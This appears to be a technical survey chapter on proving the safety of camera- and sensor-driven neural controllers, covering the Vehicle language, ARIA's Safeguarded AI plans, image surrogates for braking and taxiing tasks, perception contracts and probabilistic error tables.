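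### Passing a solver's result to a proof assistant

Proof assistants are good at general arguments about programs and physics but poor at networks. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, put the largest network that anyone had verified purely in a proof assistant at a few hundred neurons, while specialised solvers can handle some properties of networks with millions. Their language, Vehicle, connects the two kinds of tool. It splits a safety proof into three statements:

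1. The system is safe with any component that has property Φ, which engineers state in ordinary units such as metres.
2. Any network with property Ξ, which concerns its rescaled inputs and outputs, has property Φ once the scaling is included.
3. The trained network has property Ξ.

A proof assistant suits statement 1 and a solver suits statement 3. Statement 2 suits neither, because it mixes meaningful quantities with thousands of unlabelled numbers. Daggitt and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. With Vehicle, the engineer writes Φ and the scaling once, and the tool derives Ξ from them.

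The example is a car on a straight road 6 m wide in a crosswind. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 m. A neural controller reads the current and previous sensor values, *s*₁ and *s*₀, and outputs a change *c* in sideways velocity. The car must never leave the road.

If *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the car's previous and current positions, the next one is

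*p*₂ = 2*p*₁ − *p*₀ + *c* + (change in wind)

The velocity and the wind speed have dropped out, because the last movement, *p*₁ − *p*₀, already contains both. Replacing the positions with sensor readings adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 m. Suppose the controller always satisfies

|*c* + 2*s*₁ − *s*₀| < 1.25

for readings up to 3.25 m from the centre. Then the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 m from the centre, so the car is still on the road and the next reading is again within 3.25 m. Daggitt and colleagues carried out the full induction in Agda, a proof assistant. The inequality for *c* is property Φ.

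The network does not receive metres. Its inputs are *x*₁ = (*s*₁ + 4)/8 and *x*₀ = (*s*₀ + 4)/8, which turns the range from −3.25 to 3.25 m into 0.09375 to 0.90625, and the inequality into

2.75 < *c* + 16*x*₁ − 8*x*₀ < 5.25

This is property Ξ. Although it has only two inputs, an engineer would struggle to see how it relates to a car in the wind. Vehicle turned it into two queries for Marabou, one for each side of the inequality, and Marabou had to show that no input violates either side. Vehicle can also turn the same specification into a training penalty, but this does not guarantee that the finished network complies.

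Agda calls Vehicle to check whether the property holds, without needing access to the network's weights. Vehicle looks up the stored answer and checks a digital fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint changes and the proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version. Storing the answer also saves time, since Agda users recheck their files several times a minute and can't wait for a solver each time. An earlier paper on the language, *Vehicle* (2022), reports a proof about a similar car whose network has more than 20,000 nodes.

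Several links in this chain are still unproved. Agda accepts the solver's result from Vehicle without checking it, although the developers hope to replace this with certificates that Agda can check. They have proved that Vehicle translates specifications correctly for training and for the solver, but not for Agda. Vehicle also treats the network's numbers as exact, while real networks store them in 4 to 32 bits. Daggitt and colleagues call their example a toy, and the method does not readily apply to tasks such as recognising pedestrians in images, because it needs a property that someone can write down.

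### ARIA's search for a common modelling language

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding Safeguarded AI, a much broader attempt to solve the language problem. *Programme Discussion Report* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the goal as one language for the behaviour of real systems, their safety properties and the neural controllers inside them. The report calls existing schemes, such as Modelica (a language for simulating physical systems) and DTDL (a format for describing digital replicas of equipment), "not adequate" for probabilistic models of real systems, let alone for proofs that a neural controller meets a probabilistic specification. Vehicle was on the agenda of the meeting that the report summarises.

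Much of that meeting concerned how to combine two kinds of uncertainty. In the braking example, the position of the first picture may have a known probability distribution, while the camera error has only a known limit. Mathematicians have good tools for each kind separately, and Dalrymple reports that researchers around the programme had recently found one that covers both. In a language without such a tool, a modeller has to invent probabilities for the camera error or discard the known ones for the position.

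*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026) sets out a revised plan in which ARIA wants a common mathematical basis for defining and combining languages such as differential equations, hybrid automata and models of random processes. This basis would draw on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Each proof would come with a certificate, which is much easier to check than to find. The braking car's invariant is a simple example. For neural controllers, AI systems would search for certificates and a small, trusted program would check them.

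These are aims, and the plan contains neither a finished language nor a verified pipeline. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is due to produce a reference definition of the languages and an open-source toolkit. The plan's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on combining stability certificates through assumptions and guarantees, and CatColab, a modelling tool from the Topos Institute, but doesn't identify either as a product of the programme. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, with physical systems to follow as the tools mature.

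Ammann explains that AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected, so the agency moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to the toolkit. The measured evidence in the document is from a related task, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, work that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The reading list also includes two 2025 papers on AI systems that write formal mathematical proofs, one of them at the level of the mathematics olympiads. Success at these tasks makes AI-written proofs about pipelines more plausible, but the tasks don't test AI on such proofs. Verifying a car also requires deciding how to describe the car, the road and the camera, a step that olympiad problems don't require because they are already stated.

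A proof checker can reject a wrong proof regardless of who wrote it, but it can't detect a wrong description of the road. Ammann accepts this and expects that, as AI systems write more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that help people examine these specifications and assumptions, for instance by showing edge cases and anything left unstated.

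### Whether the model is true

The main objection to all these methods is that a model written in a shared language can still be wrong about the world. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that perception models, planners, simulators and safety cases may each be built on different ideas of uncertainty and of the conditions in which the system may operate. Writing them in one language would make it easier to notice a mismatch, such as a planner that assumes a 2 m error and a safety case that assumes 1 m, but would not show which figure is right.

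*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier provides a proof of safety or a bound on the probability of harm. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so the model should cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, over-approximate them. The framework also allows several world models, or a probability distribution over them, when nobody knows which is correct.

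Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that testing has the same weakness. A million safe miles are weak evidence of future safety if human drivers become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them. Stating a model's assumptions at least lets other people dispute them, and Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare the model with sensor data during operation.

This is a good reply to anyone who prefers testing alone, but the objection still holds wherever over-approximation is not feasible. The crosswind proof has no slack. If the sensor can be off by 0.26 m instead of 0.25 m, the sum becomes 3.03 m and the proof no longer shows that the car stays on the road. An engineer can allow for a worse sensor by requiring more of the controller, because a single number describes the sensor's whole behaviour. No such number exists for a camera on a public road, and nobody can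 list all the images it might produce.

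## Modelling the camera so that a perception network can be verified

The formal model of the braking car replaced the camera and the network with the assumption that no estimate is off by more than 2 m. A network verifier takes a set of input images and returns bounds on the network's outputs for them, but the safety property is stated only in terms of distances and speeds. To prove the property with the actual network in place, someone has to specify which images the camera could take at, say, any distance between 10 and 12.5 m.

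Much work on network verification starts from one image and lets each pixel change by a small amount. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) explain that this works poorly for moving machines because a slight turn of the camera can change every pixel. Pixel limits wide enough to include the turned view would also allow a huge number of meaningless images.

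An integrated model that keeps the real network therefore needs an image surrogate, a function *g* that produces an image from the state *s* and sometimes also from conditions *z*, such as lighting. The network *N* then outputs *N*(*g*(*s*, *z*)). This combined function takes a few numbers as input instead of thousands of pixels, so a tool can propagate sets of states through the whole loop.

### Projecting a known scene

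When the shape of the scene is known, *g* can come from geometry. In a pinhole camera, a point *x* metres to the side and *d* metres ahead appears *fx*/*d* pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Suppose the braking car's camera has *f* = 100 and the obstacle is black, 2 m wide and straight ahead, against a white background. Its edges appear 100/*d* pixels from the centre, which is 10 pixels at 10 m and 8 pixels at 12.5 m. Between these distances, in the rows the obstacle covers, the columns within 8 pixels of the centre are always black and those beyond 10 are always white. Only the two columns in between on each side can vary.

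A simple bound would let each of these columns take any brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). But that includes images in which the obstacle is wide on the left and narrow on the right, which no distance produces. A bound that depends on the distance is tighter. The column between 8 and 9 pixels from the centre has a brightness of 9 − 100/*d*, or 0 if that is negative, and for every distance from 10 to 12.5 m

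0.72*d* − 8 ≤ brightness ≤ 0.4*d* − 4

At 12 m the true brightness is 0.67, and the bounds are 0.64 and 0.8. The bounds for all columns contain the same *d*, so the verifier can account for both edges moving together.

Mitra and colleagues describe two ways of using such a camera model. NNLander-VeriF, a tool for aircraft that land by camera, represents the pinhole camera as a neural network and joins it to the landing network, so that an ordinary network verifier can analyse them together. This camera network is specific to one runway. The other method keeps camera and scene separate and builds the scene from triangles. It divides the vehicle's positions into regions within which the camera takes exactly the same image, and follows each region through the loop. There can be as many regions as there are possible images, and analysing scenes with up to 800 triangle edges took about an hour.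 A later version handles many images at once and scales much better.

Estornell and colleagues deal with scenes whose parts move differently. One of their test systems is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two links. They cut the picture into a background and one layer per link, each with a mask that marks which pixels the link covers. The first link's layer rotates by the first joint angle. The second link's layer rotates by its own angle and then shifts to wherever the first link ends. Each step of the analysis starts from a range of states, such as a first angle between 45° and 50°, and goes through four calculations:

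1. A tool called DeepG computes linear bounds, like those above, on every pixel of each moving layer and its mask.
2. The method combines the layers. For one layer over a background, each pixel is *m* × (layer colour) + (1 − *m*) ×, where *m* is the value of the mask.
3. It bounds the commands that the network can give on the resulting images.
4. It bounds the states that the system can reach under those commands, and these become the starting range for the next step.

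The products in the second calculation and the neurons in the third are not linear. A method called CROWN replaces each with linear upper and lower bounds that hold over the relevant range. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input *x* lies between −1 and 3 has an output of at least 0 and at most 0.75(*x* + 1). CROWN then combines these bounds into a single upper and lower bound for the whole calculation.

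Estornell and colleagues tested six-layer controllers on Acrobot, a pendulum and CartPole (a cart balancing a pole), which are standard tasks from Gym, a collection of simulated control problems. For colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the images for one step took 4.3 s for the pendulum, 17.3 s for CartPole and 26.2 s for Acrobot. The reachable sets remained useful for several steps but became looser with each one, especially for Acrobot's second link. They were also looser for larger images, but each image size had its own controller, which may partly explain the difference. Estornell and colleagues compared the reachable sets with sampled states but didn't report what share of starting states the method could certify as safe.

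The geometric bounds are sound if the combined layers match the camera's image exactly. This is a reasonable assumption for a drawn pendulum but not for a street, where objects cast shadows and the view doesn't divide into a few rigid layers. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) extends the geometric approach to more realistic scenes made of Gaussian splats, soft coloured blobs that a program fits to photographs. It bounds every image such a scene can produce over a continuous range of camera positions. It could prove, for instance, that no object comes into view while the camera pans through a certain angle. The hard part is bounding each blob's shape as the camera moves, which requires bounds on the inverses of many matrices at once.

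### One learned image for each state

A learned surrogate needs only example images labelled with their states, not a description of the scene. Early surrogates, including a model of an aircraft's taxiing camera, were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN produces an image from the state and a few random numbers, so it can produce different images of the same state. A verifier has to limit the range of these numbers, but they have no physical meaning, so nobody can say which limits correspond to real conditions. Wide limits also cause false alarms because they allow a large set of images.

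*Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the random numbers, so each state has exactly one image. The surrogate is a decoder, a network that expands a few numbers into an image. Three ordinary layers turn the state into a small grid of values, and three more enlarge the grid to a greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels.

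The researchers trained the decoder to reproduce camera images, with extra weight on the pixels that matter for control. They also penalised any difference between the controller's command on the generated image and its command on the real one, because an image in which the pole is slightly out of place may look accurate and still produce the wrong command. This penalty depends on the controller, so a new controller may need a new surrogate.

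At each step, the verifier takes a box of states and computes linear bounds on the command across the decoder and the controller together. It then bounds the next states. If the result is too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the starting box and tries again. Halving a box along all four of its variables creates 16 smaller ones, so action-guided splitting chooses the variable that most affects the controller's actions over the following steps, which the tool estimates from simulated runs. In the braking task, 53% of the splits were along the strength of the brakes and the car's basic deceleration. Neither is visible in the camera image, but both change the distance in later images.

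The table shows the share of starting states for which each method found no certificate before time ran out. MountainCar is another Gym exercise, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill.

| Task | Time limit | Uniform splitting | Best rival splitting rule | Action-guided splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 400 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Pendulum | 400 s | 22.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
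| CartPole | 800 s | 27.5% | 17.9% | 8.2% |
| Braking | 800 s | 87.2% | 61.0% | 55.6% |

Action-guided splitting helped with the two tasks that have four uncertain quantities and made little difference to the others. Even so, more than half of the braking task remained unresolved. Geng and colleagues traced most of the excess width of the reachable sets to the camera. On average, bounding the decoder and controller caused 67% to 78% of it, depending on the task, and the equations of motion caused the rest. For boxes a tenth as wide as the full starting range, the decoder and controller accounted for 83% to 96%.

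With the same verifier and starting boxes, the decoder's reachable sets were 2 to 637 times smaller than those of a GAN surrogate. This is partly because the decoder's images were more accurate, with 3 to 17 times lower squared pixel error. But the decoder also produces only one image per state, which leaves the verifier less variation to bound. If a real camera sees the same obstacle in morning and evening light, the decoder can represent at most one of those views, and a proof based on it does not cover the other.

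### Adding the height of the sun

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, allows several images per state but describes the variation with physical quantities. In the braking experiments, the only such quantity is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. The state determines the layout of the picture and the altitude *z* changes its appearance. A small decoder first turns the state into a set of features. The surrogate then adjusts each feature *h* by

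(1 + *γ*(*z*)) × *h* + *β*(*z*)

where *γ* and *β* are linear functions learned in training. It makes a similar adjustment to the finished image.

The verifier can handle every part of this network with standard bounds except the product of *γ* and *h*, both of which vary. If *γ* is at least *γ*₀ and *h* at least *h*₀, then (*γ* − *γ*₀)(*h* − *h*₀) can't be negative, so

*γh* ≥ *γ*₀*h* + *h*₀*γ* − *γ*₀*h*₀

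The right-hand side is linear, and similar inequalities bound the product from above. The surrogate has 28,591 trainable parameters, and training it on frames from CARLA took about half a minute. Unlike Geng and colleagues, the researchers did not tune it to the controller.

In their braking task, a car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. Every 0.05 s, a perception network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a neural controller uses the estimate and the true speed to control the brakes. The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells. They first used thousands of sampled runs to search each cell for a collision, then tried to prove the remaining cells safe by propagating sets of states forward from the start. Where that failed, they also worked backwards, computing which states could lead to a collision and showing that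 the forward sets did not contain them.

The table compares their results with those of an earlier verifier by Cai, Fan and Bak (2025).

| Surrogate | Verifier | Proved safe | Collision found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Sun-altitude model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

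Akinwande and colleagues proved 3,867 more cells safe in the grey task than Cai, Fan and Bak did. Forward propagation alone settled 2,208 of these, the backward analysis settled 1,105, and tighter bounds and finer splitting settled nearly all the rest. Nearly all the unresolved cells in the last row had not yet been analysed. The researchers estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total if the colour task follows the same pattern as the grey one.

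The number of cells with collisions is a poor measure of the perception network, because even a perfect camera could not prevent a collision in about 32% of the starting states. Under full braking this car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so from speed *v* it needs at least *v*²/15.86 metres to stop, which is more than the available distance in those states.

The complete result in the middle row also concerns the less realistic surrogate. Akinwande and colleagues report that the GAN reproduces the average brightness of the road scene but not its structure. The GAN's random inputs range only from −0.01 to 0.01, compared with −0.8 to 0.8 for the taxiing camera's GAN.

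For the colour task, the researchers replaced the benchmark's perception network, which uses attention (weighing all parts of an image against each other), with a simpler convolutional one. In a separate test with about 10 GPU-hours for each network, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 m against 0.38 m. A developer may therefore have to choose between a network that estimates distances well and one that a tool can verify. Retraining also means repeating the verification, and Mitra and colleagues list transferring proofs from one version of a network to the next as an open problem.

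### What the proofs cover

The theorem for a cell in the last row of the table is that the car stops in time from every state in the cell, whatever sun altitude between 0° and 90° the surrogate uses at each step. It applies to the perception network, the controller and the equations of motion when they are connected to the surrogate. The altitude can change freely between images, so the proof includes runs in which the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead in 0.05 s. This makes the proof stronger than necessary, but a collision found in the model could depend on such a jump. The researchers compute the bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and do not claim that the bounds remain sound under rounding errors, which leaves a small numerical gap in the proof.

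The theorem holds with a real camera if, in every state, any output the network gives on a real image is one it could also give on some surrogate image for that state, even if the surrogate does not reproduce every real image. None of the three studies proves that this condition is met.

Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely the model's images matched simulated frames kept out of training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the colour model's root-mean-square pixel error was 0.118, against 0.191 for the GAN used in an earlier colour version of the task. The comparison favours the new model somewhat, because it received the true sun altitude of each frame and had trained on frames from the same collection. More importantly, an average error can't be used in a proof, because a single inaccurate image could delay braking. The researchers state that no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to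 the camera.

Geng and colleagues likewise measure errors in images, commands and trajectories, and their certificates apply only to the surrogate system. An earlier version of the paper included a measured error in the guarantee through conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample of past errors to set a limit on the next one. The researchers ran the system twice from each random starting state, once with the original images and once with the surrogate, and recorded the largest gap between the two trajectories. With 99 pairs, for example, the 95th smallest gap is a limit that the gap in a new pair has at least a 95% probability of not exceeding. The researchers then widened the final reachable set by this limit.

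Among the cells from which sampled runs always reached the goal, the share that the method could certify fell from 96% to 94% for MountainCar, from 93% to 65% for the pendulum and from 85% to 13% for CartPole. In CartPole, the limit was 0.093 and the pole's angle has to end within 0.21 radians of upright, so the correction used up almost half the allowed range on each side. The 95% applies to starting states drawn at random from the whole range, not to each cell separately, so all the failures could come from the same few cells. The original images in the Gym tasks were computer drawings, so these tasks did not test the gap between drawn images and those from a physical camera.

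A co-simulation does not need the surrogate. It can use a detailed renderer, full-size images and the original attention network, but each run tests only one sequence of images. In the grey braking task, sampling found all 3,464 cells that contain a collision, and the proofs established that there were no others. The sampling was feasible only because the surrogate is fast. It used 5,000 samples per cell, or 50 million runs for the whole grid. A CARLA test took 30 seconds in the SimFusion experiments, and at that speed the same number of runs would take about 47 years on one machine.

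The renderer can show a wider range of conditions than a learned surrogate. An engineer using CARLA can test the car in rain by changing a setting. With a surrogate, the engineer has to collect new training images and add rain as another variable, which gives the verifier a larger set of images to bound at every step.

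## Replacing perception with a contract or an error distribution

An image surrogate keeps the real network in the formal model but requires a description of the images the camera could take. The alternative is to replace both the camera and the network with a description of how the estimates relate to the true state, as the braking model did with its 2 m error limit. The network can then be any size, because no tool has to analyse it.

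Hsieh gives two reasons for treating the camera and the network as one block. First, the combined block takes in a state and outputs an estimate, each only a few numbers long, whereas an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Second, engineers can define a correct output for the block. A car always has a true distance from the centre of its lane, which they can compare with the estimate, but nobody can list the pixel patterns that count as a lane marking in every light.

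### What a perception contract states

A perception contract is a relation *M*(*s*, *ŝ*) that holds when *ŝ* is an acceptable estimate for the true state *s*. For the braking car, the contract so far has been |*ŝ* − *s*| ≤ 2. Mitra and colleagues point out that the permitted error can also vary with the state, which can make a contract much easier to meet. Suppose that *B* = 14 m and the brakes respond without delay. At 10 m/s, the car takes exactly one picture between 10 and 11 m from the obstacle. If that picture triggers braking, the car stops in time, and braking earlier is safe too. This contract is therefore enough:

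if 10 < *s* ≤ 11, then *ŝ* ≤ 14

A network that is off by 20 m at a distance of 60 m meets this contract but not the one with a uniform 2 m limit. The developer also learns at which distances to collect the most test images.

A safety proof that uses a contract has two obligations:

1. Conformance: in every state and condition that the contract covers, the network's estimate satisfies *M*.
2. Correctness: the rest of the system is safe even if perception returns the worst estimates that *M* allows.

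Together, correctness and conformance imply that the real system is safe, provided that the contract covers every state the system can reach. Correctness can be proved with the same methods used for any other integrated model, such as an invariant or set propagation. Conformance is harder to establish. A network verifier cannot check it because the contract refers to the true state, which is not part of the image, so engineers have to run the network on images whose true state they know. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) validates conformance only empirically, because the perception software is complex and depends on its surroundings in complicated ways. Loosening the contract makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

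### Landing an aircraft by camera

In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a simulated aircraft approaching a runway from 2.3 km away at 10 m/s. A network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point, or break off the landing. The researchers varied the ambient light, on a scale from 0.2 to 1.2, and the angle of the sun to the runway, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

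Their algorithm looks for a contract and a safe range of lighting at the same time:

1. It samples states and lighting conditions and runs the perception software on the resulting images.
2. It fits a contract to the results. For each state, the contract allows estimates within some radius of a central value, and both numbers vary with the state.
3. It computes the aircraft's reachable set under this contract.
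4. If the reachable set stays inside the boxes, the algorithm stops. If the set lies entirely outside a box at some moment, the algorithm reports a failure. Otherwise it splits the starting states, removes lighting conditions that cause large errors, and starts again.

The researchers did not demand that every estimate satisfy the contract. They aimed for at least 90% of inputs from their sampling distribution. For a margin of *ε* = 1% and a chance of *δ* = 0.1% of being wrong, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples:

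*n* ≥ ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*²) ≈ 34,500

After 12 rounds, 92.4% of the 40,000 samples satisfied the contract, and the reachable set stayed inside the boxes. Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before sampling, but the algorithm fits the contract to the samples. Testing the contract on a fresh set of samples would give stronger evidence.

The safe range of lighting had an irregular shape. The algorithm removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed conditions with ordinary ambient light (0.95 to 1.1) and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, where glare hid the key points. At the same sun angles, perception worked reliably in dim ambient light of 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the missing light. An engineer who varied brightness and sun angle one at a time could easily miss both effects.

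All 30 simulated landings within the safe range stayed inside the boxes, but 8 of the 10 landings outside that range did not. For another set of starting positions, the algorithm found a combination of starts and lighting under which all 30 simulated landings failed.

The 30 successful landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 98.6% satisfied the contract. Violations averaged about 14 per landing, so the proof does not strictly apply to the real perception software. One landing left the computed reachable set but stayed inside the boxes. Thirty successes alone show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 10% of such landings fail.

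Li and colleagues also tested a racing drone that estimates its position from a sequence of images. They lowered the target to 70%, and 72.4% of the samples satisfied the resulting contract. All 20 simulated flights within the safe range of fog and light succeeded, and 19 of the 20 outside it failed. The system evidently tolerates many violations, but the proof does not show which ones. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) raises a similar objection to earlier work by Hsieh and colleagues, who measured how often perception fitted its abstraction but gave no formal guarantee linking the remaining errors to safety.

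### Counting errors instead of bounding them

A probabilistic abstraction allows for errors of any size by recording how often each occurs. It is a table *α*(*s*)(*y*) that gives, for each true state *s*, the probability that perception outputs *y*. Engineers divide the states into a finite number of bins, run the network on images from each bin, and count the outputs. If *C*(*s*, *y*) is the number of images from bin *s* for which the network output *y*, then

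*α*(*s*)(*y*) = *C*(*s*, *y*) / (the sum of *C*(*s*, *y*′) over all outputs *y*′)

The controller *g* turns an output into a command, and the dynamics *f* turn a state and a command into the next state. Together with the table they form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. The probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ is the total probability of the outputs that lead there:

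*P*(*s*, *s*′) = the sum of *α*(*s*)(*y*) over all *y* with *f*(*s*, *g*(*y*)) = *s*′

In the braking example with *B* = 14.9 m and errors spread evenly between −2 m and +2 m, a picture taken at 13.9 m has a 25% chance of giving an estimate above the threshold. The chain therefore moves to "12.9 m, no brake command" with probability 0.25 and to "12.9 m, brake command given" with probability 0.75. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM combines these probabilities over all paths to find the chance of a collision.

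Engineers can also work backward from the requirement on the whole system to calculate how reliable perception has to be. Mitra and colleagues describe a tool called PACTI that does this using the controller's contract.

### Taxiing in bright and dark conditions

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) builds these tables for TaxiNet, a 24-layer network used in an experimental Boeing taxiing system. TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the centre line. The paper divides the distance into five bins and the heading into three. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 m from the centre line or points more than 35° away from it.

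TaxiNet put the heading in the right bin for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones, so Watson and colleagues made a separate table for each condition. The kinds of error differed too. For an aircraft near the centre line and pointing along it, TaxiNet got both position and heading right 964 times in the bright images and reported a turn to one side 44 times. In the dark images, it got both right 499 times and made that same error 621 times.

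A scenario in this method is a fixed number of steps in one condition, here 20. Two sets of numbers summarise it: *b*(*s*), the chance of failing during the scenario after starting in state *s*, and *A*(*s*, *s*′), the chance of reaching the end in state *s*′ without failing. The paper gives a small example with two states:

| Starting state | Fails | Ends in state 1 | Ends in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
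| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Suppose the same scenario happens twice. A system that starts in state 1 fails the first time with probability 0.2 and the second time with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.14, for a total of 0.34. For a system that starts in state 2, the total is 0.21. In general, the failure probabilities for two scenarios in a row are *b*₁ + *A*₁*b*₂, so the researchers could combine stored summaries into any sequence.

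Often nobody knows the exact starting state. If *x*(*s*) is the probability of starting in state *s*, the chance of failure is the sum of *x*(*s*)*b*(*s*) over all possible starting states. This sum is linear in *x*, so linear programming can find the worst *x* within given limits. If neither state in the example has a probability above 0.7, the worst case is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. A designer who has a maximum acceptable risk can use the same sum to find every acceptable starting distribution.

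The table gives the worst-case probability that the aircraft fails in each of two scenarios. The description at the top of each column holds with a probability of at least 90%, and the linear program assigns the remaining probability to the worst possible states.

| Light | Near the centre line, heading straight | Within 4.8 m of the centre line | 4.8 to 8 m to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
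| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

The single table mixes bright and dark images, so its results are too high for bright light and too low for darkness. From a good start, it gives 30.7%, which is ten times the figure for bright light and little more than half the figure for darkness.

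The designer may not know in which order the conditions will occur. Watson and colleagues handle this with a condition on the state distribution that works like an invariant. If the condition still holds after every scenario that the system survives, and each scenario fails with probability at most *ε* whenever it holds, then *k* scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ

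In the two-state example, the condition that neither state exceeds 0.7 works with *ε* = 0.17, but not with the paper's value of 0.15, which is too low. The bound for two scenarios is then 31.1%, close to the true worst case of 30.1%. For the aircraft in any mixture of light and dark, the paper proves the rule's premises for *ε* = 0.306, which gives a bound of 84% after five scenarios. In bright light alone, *ε* = 0.01 also works, and the bound after ten scenarios is 9.6%. Each bound applies only to starts that satisfy the corresponding condition.

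The second case study simulates an F1Tenth car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. A network estimates the car's position from 21 laser distance readings. The conditions are left turns, right turns and straight segments. The car fails if it hits a wall or needs more than 30 steps for a segment. From good starts, the worst-case failure probability was 6.9% for four right turns, 33.8% for four left turns and zero for four straight segments.

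For a right turn, two straight segments and a left turn, it was 51.4%. The first three segments rarely cause failures, so nearly all the failures must happen in the left turn. The car evidently enters that turn from a worse position than it does in a series of left turns. An engineer who tested the left turn only from good starting positions would miss this.

When all three kinds of segment could appear in any order, the lowest *ε* that worked was 0.74, which is too high to be useful. Removing left turns lowered it to 0.13. Watson and colleagues advise against taking the probabilities literally, because the models are coarse, but a designer can still see that left turns need work.

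### Errors that last for many pictures

The calculation assumes that the probability of each output depends only on the lighting condition and the bin. It therefore treats two successive pictures from the same bin as independent, even though the same patch of glare may spoil both.

For the braking car with *B* = 14.9 m, the collision probability was more than nine times as high when low sun shifted every estimate in a run by the same amount as when the errors were independent. Counting outputs produces the same table *α* in both cases, so even with very fine distance bins, the Markov chain would give the lower probability for both. Engineers can correct this by including the lasting cause in the state or the scenario, but only if they know about it.

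Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use a method that does not require knowing the cause. They record complete runs and take only the largest perception error from each. Conformal prediction turns these values into a limit that the largest error in a new run stays below with, say, 95% probability. Errors within a run may be related in any way, because each run contributes a single number. At 95% probability, this limit takes at least 19 runs, whereas separate limits for each of 100 steps would take at least 1,999, because each would have to hold with 99.95% probability to give 95% overall.

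A single limit is looser than necessary in most states if the errors are large only in some, such as at high speeds, where images blur. Geng, Waite and colleagues therefore divide the states into regions and take the largest error in each region from every run. Each region gets its own limit and its own permitted probability of exceeding it, and these probabilities add up to 5%. A reachability tool then uses the limits as a perception contract. On a camera-based version of MountainCar and a small racing car with laser sensing, the resulting reachable sets were significantly smaller than with limits that vary over time. The 95% guarantee applies to new runs with the same distribution of starting states and the same surroundings.

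### Small samples and new surroundings

The probabilities in a table are estimates. If 10 of 100 images from a bin lead to a certain output, the 95% confidence interval for that output's true probability is 4.9% to 17.6%. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, account for this uncertainty by storing an interval for each output instead of a single probability. The model checker then uses the worst probabilities within the intervals, and the worst next bin wherever the dynamics allow several. This guarantees, with a stated confidence in the table, that the system succeeds with at least a certain probability.

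The first layer holds only if every interval is correct. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the bins. The algorithm published by Peper and colleagues divides it only among the outputs within each bin, so its stated confidence applies to each bin separately, and the confidence in the whole table may be lower.

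The main experiment simulates an agent that has to reach a target without hitting either of two walls, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The model checker guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, while all 1,000 runs in each of four simulated test sets succeeded. The gap comes partly from the width of the bins. In a separate test, narrowing them from 1 unit to 0.75 units raised the guaranteed rate from 3.6% to 69.5%.

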